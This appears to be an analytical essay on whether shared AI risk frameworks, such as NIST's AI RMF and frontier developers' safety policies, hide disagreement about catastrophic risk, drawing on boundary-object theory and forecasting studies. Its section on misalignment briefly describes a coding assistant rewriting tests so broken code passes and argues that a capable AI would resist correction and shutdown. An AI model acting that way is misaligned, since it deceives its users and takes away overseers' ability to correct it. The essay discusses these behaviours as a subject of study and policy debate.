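# Do shared AI risk frameworks hide disagreement about catastrophic risk or resolve it?

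## What are boundary objects and AI risk frameworks?

AI risk frameworks are documents that set out how an organisation should look for, judge and deal with the dangers of the AI systems it builds or uses. Engineers, lawyers, executives and campaigners use the same few frameworks, although they disagree, sometimes wildly, about how dangerous AI is. Does the loose wording that lets these groups share a framework also lead organisations to overlook the gravest dangers when they apply it?

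Sociologists use the term "boundary objects" for things that people can share without agreeing about them. The idea comes from a study of a zoological museum. Writers have since applied the term to almost anything ambiguous, so the museum is still the best example of what calling something a boundary object implies.

### The museum at Berkeley

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied how people with very different purposes produced reliable science together at the University of California's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology between 1907 and 1939. They concluded that such people don't need to agree first, contrary to a common assumption.

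Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum and paid for it. She saw California's animals and plants disappearing and wanted a record of them before they were gone. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted to develop a theory of how changes in the environment drove natural selection, a subject Darwin had said little about. He needed huge amounts of exact data, gathered over decades, on which animals lived where. Alexander cared a great deal about how the museum preserved its specimens but hardly at all about Grinnell's theory.

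Star and Griesemer treat the amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators as separate social worlds, meaning groups with their own work, aims and vocabulary. The collectors wanted to contribute to scholarship and gain standing for their conservation work, and they enjoyed the camping. The backwoods trappers mostly wanted money. Alexander complained in a letter that it seemed almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head and breaking the skull. The administrators valued the museum for the funds and prestige it brought. When this offended Alexander, Grinnell replied that money was the common standard.

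A set of things they could all use held them together. A bobcat skin was merchandise to the trapper, a piece of vanishing California to Alexander, and evidence about the range of a species to Grinnell, provided that someone had recorded where and when the animal died. Collectors wrote those facts in field notes, which also served as a record of their expeditions. Grinnell and his colleagues turned the notes into lists of species for each locality and then into maps, which they laid over maps of environmental factors such as temperature or rainfall to see which factor seemed to limit a species' range. The state of California worked in the same way. Collectors and conservationists drew maps of it with campsites and trails, biologists filled the same outline with shaded "life zones", an ecological concept, and the groups did not have to choose between the maps.

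Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Groups structure them loosely for shared use and tightly for use at their own sites. Star and Griesemer identify four types and say there are surely more.

| Type | Museum example | How it helps people who differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed pile of things | The specimen collection | People take what they need without negotiating over purposes |
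| Ideal type: a description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | Each group can adapt it, because it is vague |
| Coincident boundaries: one outline, different contents | The map of California | Groups work separately and still refer to the same thing |
| Standardised form | The sheet that a collector filled in for each animal | Information travels a long way without changing |

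A standardised form works by leaving things out. Star and Griesemer count the deletion of local uncertainties as one of its advantages. A biologist in Berkeley, for example, can compare sheets from many distant sites only if they all have the same boxes. Star described a drawback in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, a retrospective essay of 2010 that is reprinted in German in Star's *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017). Doctors in nineteenth-century England had the families of epileptic patients record seizures on printed sheets, with checklists for symptoms and times. The families filled in the boxes and then wrote in the margins what they thought had mattered, such as that the patient had eaten too much hot soup, gone out in the night air, or ridden alone in a carriage. The doctors treated these remarks as unimportant, and they were left in the files. The soup was probably irrelevant,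 but the boxes had fixed in advance what would count as data, so anything else the families knew that had no box was ignored too.

Star and Griesemer's explanation has two parts, shared objects and standardised methods. Grinnell gave collectors strict, simple instructions to number all the specimens of an expedition in one series, record the altitude and county of each capture, and pay attention to punctuation. An amateur could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer argue that standardising methods differs from standardising theory. By "emphasizing how, and not what or why," it makes information compatible across groups, and differences of belief about larger matters tend to become less prominent as the groups work on the common task.

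The method left collectors' reasons for collecting open, but it was not neutral, because Grinnell had settled on his own. Star and Griesemer read his protocols partly as a record of the information his theory required. But his handout also told students to write full notes even where the information seemed of little value, since nobody could anticipate what later researchers would need.

Star and Griesemer acknowledge a managerial bias in their study, because the archives hold far more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the trappers. They also chose to study an enterprise that succeeded. Their evidence shows that people can cooperate without consensus, but not how often such cooperation fails or what the less well documented parties gave up for it.

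### When something ambiguous is not a boundary object

By 2010 the term had spread through medicine, organisation theory, design and information science, and audiences kept asking Star after lectures whether everything was a boundary object. Star had never wanted to police the term, but complained in a 2010 essay that most users had taken up one part of the idea and dropped the rest.

Boundary objects are best known for interpretive flexibility, which means that different people understand the same object differently. Star lists two further components. The first is the structure of "informatic and work process needs and arrangements", meaning that the object takes the form that the groups' shared work requires. The second is that groups that cooperate without agreeing move back and forth between a loose common version of the object and the more exact versions each group makes for itself.

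A brain map shows how the movement works. David Ferrier, a Victorian physiologist, had located functions on the surface of monkeys' brains by applying electric current. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from his monkey map onto a picture of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining Cleveland's traffic with a plan of the Paris metro. The paper was still an enormous success. Clinicians and laboratory researchers could use the map to talk to each other and trade data, and when a surgeon needed to know where to cut, he adapted the drawing to his own needs. The common version could be badly wrong and still be useful, as long as somebody did the exact work locally.

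Star also limited the concept's scale and scope, considering it most useful for studying organisations and people with work in common. Many people read the American flag differently, but that does not explain much. Star would rather have studied how the people who make, advertise and distribute flags arrange their work. By the same reasoning, "AI safety" is not a boundary object merely because it means one thing to a civil rights lawyer and another to a machine learning researcher. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's co-author and partner, wrote in the preface to the German collection that for Star the real question was *when* something is a boundary object. The same document can be one in some years or some offices and not in others.

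*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online essay, reports that Bowker and Star applied the concept of a boundary object only where the parties are relatively equal. Their counterexample is the weights and measures of colonial governments, which everyone used because they were forced to. Star and Griesemer had made a related point about the museum, where protocols that only imposed one group's vision on the rest would have been sure to fail.

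Put together, these points give a short test. A risk framework is a boundary object, at a given time and place, if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do several social worlds use it and give it different meanings?
2. Do they need it for work they have to do together, and does it keep a recognisable structure as it passes between them?
3. Does each group make the loose common version exact for its own purposes, and go back to the common version when it deals with the others?
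4. Are the groups equal enough that none can simply impose its own reading?

### The frameworks

The frameworks fall into two groups. General frameworks offer guidance to any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a hospital, bank or software company. Frontier frameworks are laws, codes and company policies aimed at the few developers of the most capable models.

The best-known general framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published it in January 2023 after Congress directed it to produce one. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic". The agency sought public input through a formal request for information, three workshops, and comment on a concept paper and two drafts.

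NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the framework's four central functions, govern, map, measure and manage, and divides them into numbered categories and subcategories. Under *govern*, a hospital considering buying a program to flag patients at risk of sepsis would decide who answers for AI systems, train its staff and write its policies. Under *map*, it would record what the program is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt, then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under *measure*, it would test the program before it goes live and monitor it afterwards. Under *manage*, according to NIST's workshop slides, organisations "forestall" the risks they have mapped and measured and respond to those that materialise, with examples ranging from insurance to "kill switches".

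In the framework, risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe" risk tolerance, so the hospital sets its own.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the other general frameworks that recur in this field. ISO 31000, which is not specific to AI, gives organisations a common procedure for managing any kind of risk: establishing the context, then identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring the risks. ISO/IEC 23894, issued in 2023 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adapts that procedure to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC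 42001, which appeals to companies that need a credential to show customers. Organisations cannot be certified against ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, because both are guidance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is the frontier framework closest to binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and a company can sign the code to show that it meets those duties. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". In the United States, the main statutes are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from the start of 2027.

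These laws build on a practice that companies began themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each company names dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire, such as being able to give serious help with making a biological weapon. It then tests for them and commits to stronger safeguards if the model reaches a certain level. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

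### Catastrophic risk and misalignment

Catastrophic risk means the risk of an event that causes mass deaths or damage on the scale of a whole society. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written to supplement the NIST framework while it was still in draft, addresses events with "very high or catastrophic consequences at societal scale". Some frontier frameworks set their own numerical thresholds for catastrophe, well below the end of civilisation.

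Misalignment is one possible cause of harm from AI. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A coding assistant that rewrites the tests so that a broken program appears to pass is misaligned in a small way. The extreme result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Misalignment and catastrophic risk overlap, but either can occur without the other. A terrorist who uses an obedient model to design a pathogen creates a catastrophic risk without misalignment, and most misaligned behaviour so far has been a nuisance or worse, but not a catastrophe. A framework can therefore address one and miss the other.

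### How well the NIST framework fits

The NIST framework easily meets the requirement that a boundary object have a flexible meaning. NIST writes that AI risks may be long- or short-term, of high or low probability, systemic or localised, and of high or low impact. That description covers both a housing lawyer's worry about biased tenant screening and a researcher's worry about human extinction. The numbered items are just as flexible. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that the "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Because the organisation sets the tolerance itself, a firm that regards loss of control as science fiction and a firm that takes it very seriously can both meet this requirement in good faith.

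The framework also resembles several of the museum's kinds of boundary object. Like an ideal type, it doesn't describe any actual organisation. It is also like a repository, because NIST lets users choose which categories to use. When a company copies the subcategories into a spreadsheet with columns for owner and status, it creates a standardised form, which leaves out information as other forms do.

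Like Grinnell, NIST standardises "how" and leaves "why" alone, but it does so much more loosely. Grinnell fixed what a collector had to write down, and the museum had no use for a specimen without a label. NIST says that its framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order. Under Map 1.5 an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, but the core prescribes no method for determining it. Two risk assessments that both follow the AI RMF may therefore not be comparable, whereas two properly labelled skins from different counties were.

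The need for joint work is clearest inside a single organisation. One team maps risks, another measures them, and managers act on the measurements. Under Govern 2.1, the organisation documents roles and lines of communication for this purpose. An engineer, a lawyer and an executive who think quite differently about AI have to reach a decision using the same file, much as the collector and the biologist had to work from the same field notes. A supplier and a customer may also need to work together this way, because the framework covers risks from third-party software and data. The idea of a boundary object fits poorly between a developer and its critics. A campaign group and an AI company can both cite the AI RMF for years without exchanging anything through it, and in that case the framework is closer to Star's flag than to Grinnell's specimens.

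NIST formally allows users to tailor its framework. Its introductory slides describe "profiles", which are versions of the framework for a specific setting that reflect the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile might cover hiring, large language models, or the gap between an organisation's present practice and its target. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026 and is revising version 1.0 of the framework itself.

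It is less clear how local versions feed back into the common one. NIST invites users to contribute tailored guidance for others to use and promises to learn from experience, but contributing is optional. Nothing in the govern, map or measure functions obliges a company to show its own version to outsiders who rely on the common text. If that version leaves out catastrophic risk, they may never find out. Ferrier's map was safe to share because a surgeon would check it before cutting, whereas the AI RMF leaves each organisation to decide what checks its own version needs.

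Equality is the most doubtful part. The framework is voluntary and anyone could comment on the drafts, but an organisation that adopts it chooses the categories and sets the risk tolerance. Even consultation with affected communities, under Measure 1.3, takes place "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The government can also have wording removed that other parties relied on. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Grinnell had to keep the trappers and collectors reasonably content because they supplied his animals, whereas a developer can work through all four of the framework's functions without help from anyone who thinks its risk tolerance is too high.

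## What do the people who share these frameworks disagree about?

People who think a developer's risk tolerance is too high can have different reasons. Some expect that AI could kill much of humanity. Others find that far-fetched and want the developer to stop wronging job applicants and benefit claimants now. Some staff inside the company may think both groups exaggerate.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements by whether they rest on definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. The drafters of a shared framework can settle a definition by writing one down, but they can't settle a fact or a moral priority that way, so they have to take a side or find words that both sides can accept.

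### How likely is a catastrophe?

People who argue about the probability of a catastrophe often have different events in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this confusion on both sides. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who warns of catastrophe, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves from weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without separating them. Philosophers generally use "existential" to cover extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the word only for extinction.

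The choice of threshold greatly affects the numbers. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Survey | What had to happen | Estimate |
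|---|---|---|
| MIT | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | Above 10% by 2030 for each of 18 risks, with no new precautions |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger event | Over 10% of the people alive die within five years | Experts, by 2030: 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

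The first and last rows may be compatible. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, some 800 times the death toll that counted as catastrophic in the MIT survey. That survey also counted a large enough financial loss, even if nobody died. Its figures are means, which a few very worried respondents can pull up, whereas the institute reports medians. Even assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the MIT experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A trade unionist and a biosecurity researcher could therefore both cite the survey on catastrophic risk but be referring to very different harms.

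Superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about the smaller event. Superforecasters have tended to be more sceptical than experts about human extinction, but they gave the smaller event a slightly higher probability than the experts did. Most of the dispute is about the most severe outcomes. A framework that mentions "high-impact" risks without specifying a magnitude doesn't address that disagreement.

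### What counts as evidence for a harm that has not happened?

Those who fear a catastrophe describe two main routes to it, which Swoboda and colleagues set out. One is misuse, and here there is already a demonstration of sorts. In 2022 researchers took a system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. The other route is misalignment, for which the argument has more steps:

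1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and prevent changes to its goal.
3. A system that can improve itself might overtake human abilities quickly.
4. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, it has reason to resist.
5. If it is far more capable than they are, it is likely to succeed.

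On this view, humanity probably gets only one chance to avoid an AI catastrophe. It would be reckless to wait for the kind of evidence that an insurer or a drug regulator normally wants, because humanity might not recover from the first clear case.

Sceptics reply that long chains of reasoning about the future have a poor record. They argue that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing every human being would be difficult even for a very capable adversary. They also think people would have chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a doomsday computer, and a machine that was built would still need somebody to keep it supplied with electricity and chips and give it access to weapons.

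Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these checkpoints come too late, since a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could get around them. They, like many of the people who are most worried, put more weight on the decision whether to build such a system. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development relied on the same idea. The two sides agree that people could stop at this point, but disagree about whether they would.

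In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether prolonged argument could narrow the gap, and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists in the field, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The institute asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100.

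At the start, the median concerned participant put the probability of such a catastrophe from AI at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. (The question covered only cognitive ability, and some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter too.) But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often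 AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were not persuaded by theory but said they would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

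Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement referred the concerned participants. The participants also had no decision to make together, unlike an engineer and a lawyer who must approve or reject a product. But the exercise did turn a vague quarrel into a list of specific disagreements, with a number for each side. So people can make a dispute explicit without resolving it, which is a third possibility besides hiding and resolving it.

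Events since then have not settled the disagreement. The collaboration followed a 2022 tournament in which, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI than on any other danger. Temperament probably explains some of that gap, since people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 tournament questions to have known answers, and reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

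Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the result above seems to favor the worried group. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The published summary of the institute's 2026 survey doesn't show whether the gap has closed, because it gives only the experts' medians for the larger event.

### Whose harm comes first?

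For many researchers in AI ethics, the main issue is the harm AI already does, not the probability of a catastrophe. Biased training data, invasions of privacy and machine-made misinformation are hurting people, often those with the least power to object. To these researchers, it seems perverse to make the victims wait while others work on a danger that may never arrive.

This leads to the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing today. *Nature* made a version of it in a 2023 editorial, as have the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as resting on four claims: that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives the leading voice in policy, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and draws legislators towards systems that don't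 exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophe. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from a dataset might do nothing about existential risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, but readers can check most of the evidence.

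In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about its present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

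This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence against the critics' best case, which concerns scarce resources such as research grants, regulators' staff and seats at a summit. A compliance team with forty hours for a risk assessment, for example, has to choose which risks to examine. But it could easily put present harms ahead of extinction risk, the opposite of what the critics fear. A bank that uses AI to approve loans has to deal with customer complaints, discrimination law and regulators' questions, and is unlikely to face similar pressure over extinction.

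Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved our full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. An executive might talk about the distant future to avoid regulation now, or about the present to avoid limits on the next model. People's motives are therefore weak evidence of which risks are real.

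### Is the remedy technical, legal or political?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as one of justice. If the problem is a badly specified goal, the remedy is largely technical, and engineers need better ways to train models, inspect their inner workings and contain the ones they don't trust. But if institutions use AI to repeat old injustices on a larger scale, better engineering might only make the injustice more efficient. The remedy is then more likely to be legal, such as liability and a right of appeal, or political, such as giving the people affected a say in whether anyone builds the system at all.

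Both camps have reasonable complaints about each other. Engineers cannot work out from terms like "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model, and ethicists ask whose values the engineers propose to align it with.

The remedies can also conflict. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Safety researchers mostly study how criminals or terrorists might misuse these models, which is a reason to restrict them. But restricting them leaves more power with a few large companies, which is one of ethics researchers' concerns. In another of the paper's examples, methods for reducing toxic output biased language models' predictions against marginalised groups. An organisation can't resolve such conflicts by listing both concerns, because a remedy for one may make the other worse.

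### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics research through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety if it contained words from their safety list and none from their ethics list, and identified pure ethics papers in the same way. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They then labelled authors by the same method and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

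That figure probably makes the divide look wider than it is. An author counts as pure safety only if none of their papers contains an ethics keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. Also, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary structure of academic networks. Their measure of distance gives a more modest result, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

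Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. They assembled 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, and distinguished four modes of engagement:

- *Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other side.
- *Disengagement* means declining to deal with the other side's arguments.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence* means pursuing separate agendas peacefully and acknowledging the other side only in words.
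- *Critical bridging* means setting out the disagreements openly and working together where possible.

A language model scored each ethics and safety paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers fell under disengagement. Of the other 163, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Confrontation was rare in both fields, but over four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%).

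Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores by hand. Their agreement with the model was moderate at first, and became substantial after they read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements. A bigger problem is that they define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but their scale doesn't distinguish refusal from silence. Someone writing about how to make image classifiers robust to noise has no particular reason to discuss welfare fraud algorithms. It is also hard to know how unusual 95.4% is without a similar count for another pair of neighbouring fields.

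Coexistence is the mode most like a shared framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, describe standards meetings at which each community states its priorities and avoids the difficult questions. They warn that this gives an appearance of unity while issues that belong to both fields "fall through the cracks". In their data, about 44% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discussed how to anticipate catastrophe and whether to frame AI risk in those terms, compared with 21% of the coexistence papers. This offers a little support for the idea that coexistence involves avoiding the subject, but with so few papers the difference was not statistically significant.

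Ethicists and safety researchers both question what safety tests can prove, in about three-quarters of the papers from each field that engaged with the other side. An ethicist may object that a benchmark doesn't measure the effect on people, while a safety researcher might worry that a probe of a model's inner workings picked up the wrong property. A framework that requires testing will satisfy neither unless it also addresses what the tests can prove.

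Both studies cover only researchers. The compliance lawyers, auditors and executives who fill in the documents also share these frameworks, but they may not belong to either camp and may never have heard of the disagreement.

### One word, two kinds of safety

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is itself a boundary object, and compares two American texts. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" means keeping the harm from ordinary use, including discrimination, within acceptable limits, with the help of independent audits. California's SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, was mainly about stopping models from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses, for instance in the hands of a malicious user. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a hiring program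 that marks down women would fail the Blueprint's standard without risking mass casualties, and a chatbot that passed its audits might still help somebody make a weapon.

Wang's other example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity under the heading of safety. Star requires a boundary object to involve shared work as well as have a flexible meaning. The order is a better candidate than the phrase "AI safety" because it gave government agencies tasks, so officials with different ideas of safety had to act on the same text.

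Wang fears almost the reverse of catastrophic risk dropping out. Wang thinks that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" serve particular commercial and political interests and close down debate about whom safety is for. For example, supporters of export controls on chips can present them as a safety measure, which makes it harder to ask whether greater tension with China might itself increase the danger. Wang also quotes Vice President Kamala Harris's remark, made around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Harris used the other camp's strongest word to argue that a different kind of victim should count too. Wang calls safety a boundary object to reopen the argument about what it means.

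In 2025 two governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In practice the institute still worked on misalignment, and that summer it launched a fund for alignment research. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute at NIST into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

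"Safety" had covered the concerns of both the civil rights lawyer and the extinction researcher. In Britain, "security" openly excluded much of the lawyer's agenda. In the United States, "demonstrable" favoured the sceptics in the dispute over evidence, since the case for loss of control rests heavily on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. Neither government had persuaded the people who lost out, but the new wording at least made clear that their concerns had been excluded. Fear of the most capable models continued after the name changed. In June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

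## How can a vague text help people cooperate and still lose a risk?

People who feel shut out of a voluntary framework can ignore it, so its drafters need wording that nearly everyone can accept. A government has more freedom when it renames an institute, because it can do so without the agreement of all its critics. Lawyers have long experience of writing text that people who disagree can all accept.

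### Agreement without shared reasons

Judges often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on any deep principle behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a paper of the same title. The participants accept a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and if they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep a divided society stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect.

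A privacy campaigner and a biosecurity researcher, for example, might both support a rule that AI companies must report serious security breaches within three days. The campaigner is worried about stolen medical records, and the researcher about a stolen model that could help someone make a weapon. Neither has to persuade the other, and a company can easily tell whether it has complied. Like Grinnell's instructions to his collectors, the rule is precise about what to do but doesn't give a reason.

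People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such agreements crucial to making a constitution. When someone brings a constitutional case, a judge has to decide whether the abstraction covers it. A voluntary AI framework has no court, so if two companies read "safe" differently, nobody has the job of deciding which is right.

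Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend incompletely theorized agreements to the two camps in AI policy, one worried about present harms and the other about long-term dangers. They think the method suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the disagreement looks intractable. Both camps might support measures against AI-generated disinformation, rules on military AI, or a norm that researchers consider misuse before they publish. If the camps present such policies together, politicians are less likely to treat the camps as rival interest groups. Stix and Maas also expect policies that assume nothing about the speed of AI progress to stay useful for longer.

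They support their case with three episodes from the history of technology:

- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. The media made the field look hopelessly split, and researchers may have missed a chance to get politicians to take its responsible development seriously.
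- **Recombinant DNA.** In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for splicing genes from one organism into another. Their openness encouraged an informed public debate.
- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s natural and social scientists joined forces against anti-ballistic missile systems. They kept to concrete goals, and won over American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

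These cases are decent evidence that a united group of experts can influence policy, but weaker evidence that people can cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. The opponents of missile defence largely shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, and most of the scientists at Asilomar shared a fear that a dangerous organism would escape from a laboratory. Asilomar's organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. That made agreement easier, but it meant the conference did not deal with people who might use the technology to kill on purpose.

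Stix and Maas concede that an agreement may be brittle, because the parties have never examined their disagreement and can't tell which new development in AI will split them. They also concede that it may come too early, since two groups that settle quickly on one policy might have found a better one if they had kept arguing.

The most serious limit is that people may agree only on a principle too broad to guide anyone. Stix and Maas distinguish a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, from the statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They call agreement on such a statement a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which the parties give up the chance to argue about principles and still get no action.

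A risk can be lost even when an agreement is precise. Stix and Maas accept that some projects will matter to only one camp, and an agenda of shared concerns will leave those projects out. Both camps can support reporting security breaches, but far fewer people outside the safety camp care whether a very capable future model would let its operators switch it off. If the joint agenda gradually becomes the whole agenda, that risk drops out.

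### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that combines a very broad principle with some more definite commitments. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails":

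1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could sign the first guardrail. An official in a benefits office might take it to mean that a clerk can overrule a computer's mistake, while an alignment researcher sees it as describing a problem that nobody has solved. Two governments might also mean quite different people by "we" when they promise that AI will do what "we" want.

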